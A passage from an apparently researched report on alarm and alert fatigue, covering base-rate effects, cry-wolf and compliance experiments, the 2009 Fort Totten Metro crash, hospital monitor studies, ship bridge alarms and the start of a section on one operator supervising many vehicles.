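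Cutting the false alarm rate by 90 per cent would raise the positive predictive value from 9.0 to about 50 per cent, whereas a monitor that caught all 100 hazards would raise it only to 9.1 per cent.

A stricter threshold does some of this. If the scores of hazards and of harmless situations follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with rates of 99 and 1 per cent is alerting at L(x) = 1, which makes sense only if a miss costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. At 100 times as much, the formula moves the threshold up until the monitor catches about 97 of the 100 hazards and sends about 240 false alarms. The positive predictive value rises to 29 per cent and the total cost falls by nearly half, but the monitor misses two more hazards. (Monitors that learn from data rarely have such tidy curves.)

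Alerting only when two monitors agree can work even better. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 hazards with ten false alarms, so 91 per cent of alerts are true. Independent errors are hard to achieve because, for example, low sun can dazzle two cameras at once.

Real systems can be far worse than the example. Ndichu and colleagues, who call the problem the base-rate fallacy, cite measurements from one large security operations centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01 per cent) related to true attacks.

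### The cry-wolf effect

In his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the cry-wolf effect after the fable. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then announced it again, while recording signs of fear such as heart rate. Volunteers reacted less strongly to a threat after an earlier one had been cancelled. However, Breznitz was studying fear, and an operator may respond promptly to an alert without feeling afraid.

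In later experiments, warnings interrupted participants while they worked on another task. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had participants keep a target on track while responding to warnings of varying predictive value, with bonuses and penalties for both tasks. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. At intermediate values, their response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Quick responses still predominated when only 39 per cent of warnings were true, but slow ones predominated at 25 per cent. These strategies were close to the best available under the experiment's bonuses and penalties, so the slow responses can't simply be put down to carelessness.

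In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, which used cockpit sounds and coloured lights at three levels of urgency. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so those whose alarms were true 75 per cent of the time responded to roughly 75 per cent of them. About 10 per cent responded to all of the alarms or none.

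Matching the response rate to the proportion of true alarms is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. Answering a random three-quarters is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, because it misses a quarter of the true alarms and still responds to most of the false ones. If only 25 per cent are true, ignoring all of them is right 75 per cent of the time and answering a random quarter is right 62.5 per cent of the time, so ignoring them all is better, provided that missing a true alarm is no more harmful than answering a false one.

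Averages can make matching look more common than it is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals by doing sums while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, about six a minute. The system caught 80 per cent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The experimenters changed how many containers were bad so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true, without altering the detector. Each correct response earned two points and each wrong one lost two.

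In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Their average response rates rose with the alarms' reliability almost as matching predicts, at least up to the group whose alarms were half true. But this smooth average came from mixing students who responded very differently, and 35 of the 56 answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, which also totalled 35 students, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

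This is far more all-or-nothing behaviour than Bliss and colleagues had seen. Part of the reason may be that Manzey and colleagues gave their students 100 practice trials with feedback and then told them exactly how often the system was right, so the students had better grounds for sticking to one policy. Being able to check alarms also matters, since a later review by Bliss of his own studies found all-or-nothing responding in at most 12 per cent of people who could check them, against up to 52 per cent of those who could not.

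In the second experiment, 80 students could open a heat image of the container before deciding. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could do no other work. Outright cry-wolf behaviour nearly disappeared: even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, most students checked almost all of them, and nobody ignored 90 per cent of them. Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions about them, because those with more reliable alarms often acted without checking. Decisions were 98 per cent correct when 10 per cent of the alarms were true, and 82 per cent correct when 70 per cent were true.

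Because of the checking, students in the three groups whose alarms were least often true sent about 61 orders per block of trials, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At the first experiment's pace of roughly one order every ten seconds, an eight-second check loses a little over one point in orders, while ignoring an alarm that is true one time in ten loses only 0.4 points on average. The students seem to have worried more about missing a fault than the scoring warranted.

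Slowing the check to about 14 seconds changed little, and only three of 60 students in the third experiment ignored more than 80 per cent of alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did affect the result. This fits an earlier finding by Bliss and Dunn (2000) that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect. A remote operator who can see a picture from the vehicle may therefore keep checking poor alerts for a long time, but stop when several vehicles need her at once.

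These experiments penalised misses and false alarms equally, which limits how far they apply to dangerous machines. Under equal penalties, a person who cannot check whether an alarm is true should answer it only if it is more likely true than false. If the penalty for a miss is 100 times that for a false alarm, she should answer any alarm with a more than 1 per cent chance of being true, which includes every alert from the monitor that is right 9 per cent of the time. Ignoring alarms was therefore sensible for most of the students who did it, but it would be dangerous for an operator responsible for a cyclist's safety.

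### Compliance and reliance

The cry-wolf experiments concern compliance, or acting on an alert. Joachim Meyer, an Israeli human factors researcher, argued in 2001 and 2004 that reliance, or assuming all is well when there is no alert, is a separate response. Compliance should depend on how often alerts are correct, and reliance on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. On this view, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, so a designer can choose which loss to accept.

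The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports him. In the three groups where silence, the absence of an alarm, was correct most often (86 to 98 per cent of the time), all the students relied on it, although the false alarms they received varied greatly. Students stopped relying on silence altogether only when it was correct less than half the time, and even then only two of ten did. When students could check the containers, they were more sensitive to misses. They inspected many more of the containers that the system had passed when the accuracy of silence fell from 98 to 93 per cent, a drop that had made no visible difference before.

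*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested the separation more directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. A synthetic voice warned some of them. After practice, there were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

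The two imperfect aids were each right in 60 per cent of trials, but erred in opposite directions.

| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Mean time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no aid, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Students with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from students with no aid on either measure, and when the aid gave an alert, they reacted as fast as students with the perfect aid. Misses therefore did not reduce compliance, which is what Meyer's account predicts.

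Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced reliance on an aid's silence as well as compliance with its alerts. They measured joystick errors in the seconds before any alert or failure, when a student who trusted the aid's silence could ignore the gauge. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms tracked worse than those with a perfect aid, evidently because they were still glancing at the gauge. They concluded that false alarms are more harmful overall than misses.

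The evidence for that conclusion comes only from the gauge task, because the two imperfect aids did not differ significantly on the joystick task. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alerts and the miss group eight, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions themselves could explain some of the harm. The miss-prone aid announced only eight of 40 failures, which made it nearly useless, so the students probably watched for failures themselves. The experiment counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, so it shows that false alarms harm an operator's work more, but not whether they cause more deaths.

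Results from other laboratories conflict. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested the independence that Meyer had proposed, and Manzey and colleagues count their results among the evidence against it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that miss-prone systems did more harm. Their student pilots steered while a traffic display warned of conflicts, and a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved performance. Yet Colcombe, in a doctoral dissertation that Wickens supervised, reports that aids with more false alarms led to worse steering and poorer working memory. These results suggest that false alarms reduce compliance in nearly all settings, while their effect on an operator's other work depends on the task and the alarm threshold. Meyer's distinction is still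 useful for diagnosing a problem, but a designer can't assume that operators will trust a silent system as much when it produces more false alarms.

### How reliable must an aid be?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below 70 per cent. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the FAA on software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none from 16 studies. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly helped, −1 if it significantly hurt and 0 otherwise, with scores of 2 or −2 for a few studies that tested several levels. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

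Rein and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, dropping some that lacked a proper unaided group. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is relative to the scatter in the data. Their line was

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 0.65. The new figure is close to the old one but much less certain, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. Worse, only two of the 12 studies contained any harmful aids, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point to find.

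The larger problem is that "reliability" here means the share of all judgements that are correct, including every correct silence. The monitor in the base-rate example has a reliability of 99 per cent and would pass easily, though ten of its eleven alerts are false. A monitor that never alerted would score 99.9 per cent. Rein and colleagues met this problem in their own aircraft software, which scored above 65 per cent when they counted all its correct silences and below the bottom of the interval when they counted none. The 70 per cent rule is therefore close to meaningless for rare hazards and is not good evidence in support of a fleet's alert service.

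They looked instead for a cut-off in positive predictive value and found no reliable relationship. Some of the comparisons suggest why. In a visual search study by St. John and Manes, only 23 per cent of the aid's alerts were true, yet people searched considerably better with it than without. They had no other task, and an aid that narrows down where to look is useful even if it is usually wrong. The harmful aids in the analysis were used by people who were also flying or steering something. A remote operator receiving alerts about several vehicles is more like these people than like the searchers.

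### Air traffic controllers and their conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers offer a test of whether false alarms teach people to ignore true ones, because their conflict alerts are often false. The software compares the speed and heading of aircraft and warns when two are likely to come too close within two or three minutes. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45 per cent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers 497 alerts at five facilities, 47 per cent of them false.

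Air traffic control centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the alerting software needs no substantial change.

The most likely explanation is that controllers are already watching the aircraft on radar and can judge the danger from that picture. Manzey and colleagues' students behaved similarly once they could open the heat image. More than half of the alerts were also true, which is fairly good by laboratory standards and above the level at which Getty and colleagues' participants slowed down. A false conflict alert usually concerns two aircraft that are near each other, so a controller can see why it sounded and may not count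 it against the system. Controllers are also trained professionals, and missing a conflict can be catastrophic, whereas a miss in the laboratory meant losing two points.

When the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system and complied with it less. This is a concern for remote operation, where a delayed video feed from an unfamiliar street may be harder to judge than a radar screen. Wickens and colleagues compared only five centres, too few to separate the effects of false alerts from those of traffic and practice, which also differed between centres.

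An unanswered alert is hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA report on several kinds of alert, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that for aircraft flying between airports, 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded. This is reasonable if controllers are nearly always right, but it cannot reveal a cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored would be counted as a nuisance.

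In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied 315 conflict alerts over eleven months in West African upper airspace. Experts judged all but two of them false. The causes included mismatched data from position sensors. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73 per cent reported more work and 38 per cent a poorer grasp of the traffic. The study did not time controllers' responses, so it cannot show whether any of them had stopped responding to alerts. The survey does suggest that false alerts burden controllers even when they arrive only about once a day. Studies of hospital wards, where a similarly large share of alarms is invalid, have found clearer signs of slower responses.

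### Trust that matches reliability

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They argue that designers should aim for well-calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. Too little trust leads people to stop using a system that would help them, and too much leads them to depend on it where it fails.

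Lee and See argue that calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a camera monitor's alerts are true 90 per cent of the time in dry weather and 30 per cent in rain, and the weather is dry half the time. An operator who always expects 60 per cent is right on average, but she trusts the alerts too little in dry weather and too much in rain. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because it doesn't vary with the system's ability. They also call for specificity, which means trust in a particular part of the system or at a particular moment. She might rightly trust the brake monitor and distrust the camera monitor in the same vehicle, or trust the camera monitor again after an engineer has cleaned the lens.

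This helps to explain why the false-alarm group in Dixon and colleagues' experiment began to check the gauge during silences. The aid had missed nothing, so the students had no reason to doubt its silence, but their trust lacked specificity. The false alarms were loud and irritating, and the students may have judged the whole system faulty. The remedy that follows from Lee and See's work is to show people how the system performs, in which conditions and why, and to let them learn from its results. Operators who close an alert and never find out whether it was true cannot calibrate their trust.

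Hiding more alerts can lead operators to trust a system too much. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose software for submarine crews that raises the threshold for alerts when the crew is busy. They recognise that a sailor who sees only a few filtered alerts may start approving them by habit. Their design therefore keeps every hidden item for audit and regularly sends some to a person for review, partly so that the reviewer keeps seeing how the software makes mistakes. They report no experiment testing the design, but it addresses a gap in most of the laboratory work, which studied systems whose faults were obvious within minutes.

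Even an operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated would face the base-rate problem. If she correctly believes that 9 per cent of her alerts are true, she knows that the next one is probably false. To respond well, she also has to remember at every alert how serious a miss could be, though she may meet the hazard itself only a few times a year.

### Alarms that show how sure they are

A monitor that shows the same red light for a score just over the threshold and for an extreme one discards information the operator could use. A likelihood alarm keeps some of it by using two or more alert levels, each for a different range of probability.

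The monitor from the base-rate example shows the effect. Keep its old threshold for an amber alert and add a higher one, for red, that only one harmless situation in 10,000 exceeds. On the same bell curves, 100,000 checks would then give:

| Alert | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 82 | 10 | 89% |
| Amber | 17 | 989 | 2% |

The operator now has 92 alerts that need her immediate attention and about 1,000 that can usually wait, although the detector is no better than before. Most of the hazards are in the first group.

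Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. A monitor indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The graded alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared a graded alarm with an ordinary two-state one, again with a second task running. Participants trusted the graded alarm more, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. Access to the raw data improved decisions with either alarm, but checking the data took time from the other task only with the two-state alarm. The graded alarm apparently helped people decide which alerts to check, and combining it with access to the raw data gave the best results.

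Other studies found no gain from graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two, and in Colcombe's dissertation, graded alerts did not offset the harm from a lower threshold. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which a fairly sensitive aid gave a verdict and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. People using the aid performed close to the least efficient of the comparison models, and combined the information much less efficiently than pairs of people do. They gave the aid too little weight despite these estimates.

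The studies differ in too many ways to establish the reason. Graded alarms seem to help most when several tasks compete for attention, the operator can check doubtful alerts, and the levels differ enough to justify different actions. Red at 89 per cent and amber at 2 per cent clearly differ enough, but with red at 60 and amber at 45, the operator would have to learn one more colour and have no clear reason to treat the two differently.

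In the table, the amber alerts contain 17 of the 100 hazards among almost 1,000 false alarms, so a far smaller share of them are real than in the original set of alerts. If the operator learns to ignore amber, the monitor's effective detection rate falls from 99 per cent to 82. A designer who adds a lower alert level therefore has to decide who will check those alerts and when. Otherwise, the service will have replaced its false alarm problem with missed hazards that the monitor had reported.

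## Alert fatigue measured at work, 2009 to 2026

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The system that kept trains apart had not detected the stationary train, and it had been failing to detect trains at that spot for five days. The failures would have raised alarms in the control centre, which received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week.

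### The lost train at Fort Totten

A track circuit detects trains through the rails. The Washington Metro had about 3,000 of them, each covering one section of track, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). Equipment at one end of a section sends a signal into the rails. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the section counts as empty if the signal reaches the other end and occupied if it doesn't.

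Near Fort Totten, faulty electronics in a track circuit produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. On 17 June, after technicians replaced part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, the signal became strong enough to interfere with train detection. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it and showed the section as empty.

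An undetected train receives no speed command and brakes, but at normal speed it has enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detects it again. The driver of train 214 was slowing behind another train, so he entered the section where detection failed at about 25 miles an hour, well below the 45 the system allowed, and his train stopped entirely inside it. The system then commanded the next train, number 112, to accelerate to 55. A curve and a fence hid train 214 until it was too late for train 112 to stop.

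Software in the control centre checked for track sections whose signals did not match train movements. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms for sections that appeared occupied with no train nearby, and about 3,000 for sections that appeared empty although a train seemed to be on them. Most alarms of both kinds came from the same 100 or so track circuits, many of which flickered between "occupied" and "vacant" with no train present. The transit authority had therefore classed both kinds as minor, and the computer acknowledged and deleted any minor alarm that nobody had dealt with after 60 seconds. The alarms from the Fort Totten section cleared automatically, and controllers did not have to act on them.

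The flickering circuits also put more than 1,000 "ghost trains" a week on the controllers' screens. To remove them, the software deleted any train symbol whose track signals had been missing for 30 seconds, and it did so without raising an alarm. It could delete a real train's symbol in the same way if the train was standing on a section of track that could not detect it.

The NTSB judged that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and concluded that nobody could have expected them to know of the danger or warn either driver. The desensitisation is an inference, because the investigators had no measurements of how controllers responded to alarms. The NTSB did not list the alarms in its statement of probable cause, which it attributed to the failed circuit and the transit authority's neglect of a test that would have found the fault. That test was developed after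 two trains nearly collided in 2005. Even fully attentive controllers might not have prevented the crash, because it was unclear how they should respond to such an alarm and their screens were not designed to warn of a collision.

The alarm rate was not overwhelming. Averaged over a week, 8,000 alarms come to about eight every ten minutes, shared among three consoles that each displayed only their own part of the network. An even split would give each console fewer than three, about the rate on an ordinary day at Longford, although controllers also received other alarms and trains were busier by day. The controllers could probably have looked at every alarm, but they had no reason to.

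After the accident, the authority's engineers began using an existing software tool twice a day to check for circuits that had lost trains. They also started work on a better tool, which uses train length, section length and the maximum possible acceleration to reject false reports. An experimental version detected a lost train within minutes and e-mailed an on-call signal engineer, who could get the circuit repaired.

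### False alarms, nuisance alerts and overload

Accident reports and surveys often use "alert fatigue" for false alarms, nuisance alerts and overload, which have different remedies. Overload means a person receives more alerts than she has time to handle. It would slow her down even if every alert were true and important, and the remedy is fewer alerts or more people.

The Fort Totten alarms show how hard it can be to distinguish false alarms from nuisance alerts. An alarm that a track circuit had "failed occupied" was false if a controller took it to mean a train was there, but correct as a report of a faulty circuit. It was a nuisance alert for the controller, who could not repair the circuit, but it might have been worth a visit from a signal technician. The accident therefore can't show how much harm came from false alarms and how much from correct alarms sent to the wrong person.

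To separate the causes of alert fatigue, a study has to judge whether each alarm was correct and whether it needed action, time the response, and record what else the person was doing. Hospital researchers have come closest to doing this. Surveys of security analysts by companies that sell alert-filtering software are much weaker evidence, because they record opinions about workload and the companies benefit if analysts report being overloaded.

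### What hospital monitors report

In 2010 the American press reported the death of a patient whose heart monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before their heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Government investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded everything the monitors produced for all 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear a new alarm about every four minutes.

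Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible alarms that warned of six types of dangerous heart rhythm. They compared each alarm with the full set of heart traces and, where available, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8 per cent of the alarms were false. When two of them independently rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 per cent.

That figure covers only six types of alarm, which made up about 3 per cent of the audible ones, and a single patient accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms checked. The monitor kept missing this patient's heartbeats because the signal was weak on most of the electrodes, although the chest electrode gave a usable signal throughout. The share of false alarms also varied by type, from 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, to 97 per cent for one kind of slow heart rhythm.

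Many true alarms needed no action either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the problem each time. Treatment guidelines call for drugs only if the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted that long. Those 12, all life-threatening, came from six patients. Another type of alarm sounded 4,361 times for a rhythm that doesn't need treatment, so those alarms would all have been a nuisance even if the monitor had detected the rhythm correctly every time.

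Unadjusted alarm settings made the problem worse. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, at or just above the hospital's standard alarm limit of 130. The monitor produced about 15,300 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,400 for the high rate, and the patient averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message, but nobody did.

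Drew and colleagues can separate false alarms from nuisance alerts because they checked whether an alarm was true and, for some types, whether it justified treatment. They did not measure how nurses responded, so the study documents conditions that could cause fatigue but does not show that anyone was fatigued.

Alarm counts from different hospitals are hard to compare, partly because studies count different things. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, an audit of another intensive care unit, found about 41 monitor alarms an hour per occupied bed, of which staff acted on 5 per cent. The San Francisco monitors produced about 53 an hour counting the silent messages, but only eight without them.

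### How long nurses take to respond

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured responses to alarms directly. They put up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. Reviewers then watched the recordings and judged whether each alarm had reported the child's condition correctly and whether it needed a response. An alarm counted as needing a response if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have.

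Their figures for alarms about a patient's condition divide as follows:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| Incorrect | 24% | 61% |
| Correct, no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Correct and needing action | 13% | 1% |

Most alarms on the ward were wrong, often because of a poor signal from the oxygen sensor, while most in intensive care were correct but unnecessary. Heart rate alarms in intensive care were correct 95 per cent of the time but needed action only 1 per cent of the time, so a more accurate heart monitor would bring almost no benefit there.

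Bonafide and colleagues next timed how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. Entering the room or looking in through a window counted as a response. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half of the alarms and to 90 per cent of them.

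| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half | Intensive care: 90% | Ward: half | Ward: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

The typical response time became ten times as long in intensive care but hardly changed on the ward, where the slowest responses went from 25 minutes to more than an hour. A statistical model fitted to the same data shows a smoother rise in response times, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care and from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. The top group in intensive care contains only 27 alarms, and the researchers could not confirm a difference between the middle and top groups in either unit.

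This fits the cry-wolf experiments, but fatigue is only one possible explanation. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may need more care, or the nurse may have another patient who does. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and either could account for the whole difference. The researchers also favoured patients with unusually many alarms. Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

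Slow responses may also have been reasonable. When an alarm sounded, the nurse's phone usually showed only the room number and the word "monitor", whether the child's heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped off a toe. One alarm in a hundred on the ward needed action, so a nurse who finished feeding another baby before going to look was usually right to do so. But the same delay was dangerous when an alarm did need action, and she could not tell from the message which alarms those were.

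The same team later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on a ward. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports totals of 551 hours and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. After adjustment for other factors, the median response time was 10.4 minutes. Response time depended on circumstances such as whether the child was receiving complex care, so a long average delay does not by itself show that nurses had stopped paying attention.

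In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. An alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average in the two larger departments and every two minutes in the rural one. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and half of the low-severity ones within 132 seconds. For high-severity alarms, the median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour; for low-severity alarms, it rose by one second for every 4.8 extra.

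At those rates, 120 more alarms an hour would add about a second to the response to an urgent alarm and 25 seconds to the response to a minor one. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to urgent alarms and let the others wait, as a priority system intends. But confirming an alarm may mean only that somebody pressed a button to stop the noise, whereas Bonafide and colleagues measured the time until a nurse looked at the patient. Johansson and colleagues related confirmation times to the total number of alarms, so their result is evidence about overload but cannot show whether false alarms or nuisance alerts slowed staff more.

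A similar difficulty arises with coding agents, AI programs that write and run software and ask their user's permission before running some commands. If a user approves 95 of 100 requests, she may have stopped reading them, or 95 of them may have been harmless, and researchers can't tell which from the approval rate alone. To detect fatigue, they would have to slip in requests that she ought to refuse and see whether she approves more of them late in the day or after a long run of harmless ones.

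### Fewer alarms, better care?

On-delays like those in process plants can sharply reduce hospital alarms. In one cardiac unit that Drew and colleagues studied, monitors produced 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply. The medical definition requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91 per cent of the alarms lasted a minute or less. A one-minute delay would have removed nearly all of these short alarms without missing any event that met the definition, though staff would have been alerted to each real event a minute later.

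Delaying alarms to filter out brief ones is risky when they track a newborn's oxygen level. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less and many lasted only two seconds. A 30-second delay would silence most of them, but an alarm's length doesn't show whether a short dip in oxygen was an early sign of trouble. A ward could therefore report 87 per cent fewer alarms without knowing whether the delay had made any baby safer.

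Training is meant to change how staff respond to alarms, without reducing the number of alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared intensive care nurses' responses to alarms before and after they received a manual on handling them. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9 to 46.9 per cent. Nurses still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half of the alarms, and patients benefit from the improvement only if the extra responses went to alarms that mattered. The before-and-after comparison also can't rule out the effect of other changes on the unit.

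Showing that a new alarm policy benefits patients would take a very large trial. In San Francisco, only six of 461 patients had sustained, life-threatening fast rhythms in a month. If a new policy saved one of them, researchers could not distinguish that from chance without following many hospitals for a long time. Monitors produce thousands of alarms every day, so researchers can detect a change in the count within a week, which helps explain why studies so often report it. Counts are still useful for finding bad settings, such as the heart rate limit of 130, but as evidence of safety they need at least one other measure, such as the number of serious events that staff noticed late, before and after the change.

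### Alarms on working ships

Lloyd's Register, a British classification society that sets technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them, began a field study because it had evidence that crews struggled with the number and frequency of alarms, especially when time was short. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reports that researchers went aboard 15 ships, staying up to 14 days on some, and collected the views of 65 watchkeeping seafarers through interviews and questionnaires. They also obtained more than 12 years of alarm and event logs and discussed alarms with more than ten shipowners.

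In one part of the study, the researchers tested what the IMO bridge standard achieves in practice by recording the alarm load on bridge officers aboard two modern sister ships making similar voyages. Both ships had fully integrated bridges and complied fully with the standard, so old equipment or a shipowner who ignored the rules cannot explain any excess of alarms. The standard sets no hourly limit on alarms.

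In a foreword, Duncan Duffy, a technology director at Lloyd's Register, attributes part of the problem to the way alarm requirements accumulate. One rule may require an alarm on the steering gear, another on a fuel pump and a third on the fire detectors, each for a good reason. The shipyard installs them all, but the people who wrote each rule did not have to consider how many alarms the officer already had. Better sensors would not remove this cause of overload, since every alarm might be correct and worth having by itself.

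Logs of this kind can show how many alarms arrived, how closely together, and from which equipment, but usually not whether an alarm was false or whether the officer needed it. A log entry for high cooling-water temperature looks the same either way. The interviews help fill that gap, since an engineer can often say which alarms he expects every time the ship enters port. They are weaker evidence on response times, because people rarely remember how long they took to answer a routine alarm. Schliemann-Haug assigned that question to a separate part of the project, which was to look for practical ways to set the minimum time a safety-related alarm must give the crew to act. Lloyd's Register has also made much of the data public, so other researchers can test their filtering rules on alarms from working ships.

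## One operator and many vehicles: deciding which alerts are worth an interruption, 2003 to 2022

The bridge officers in the Lloyd's Register study each looked after one ship, and a control-room operator usually has one plant, but military planners wanted one person to supervise several robots. In the 2000s an unmanned aircraft needed several people to run it, and the American forces that flew the Predator drone were short of operators. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe research meant to invert that ratio with vehicles that mostly run themselves. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, considered it crucial to a mission's success that operators divide their attention efficiently when time is short. An alert about one vehicle takes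 the operator's attention away from all the others, so sending even a correct and useful alert immediately may be a mistake.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

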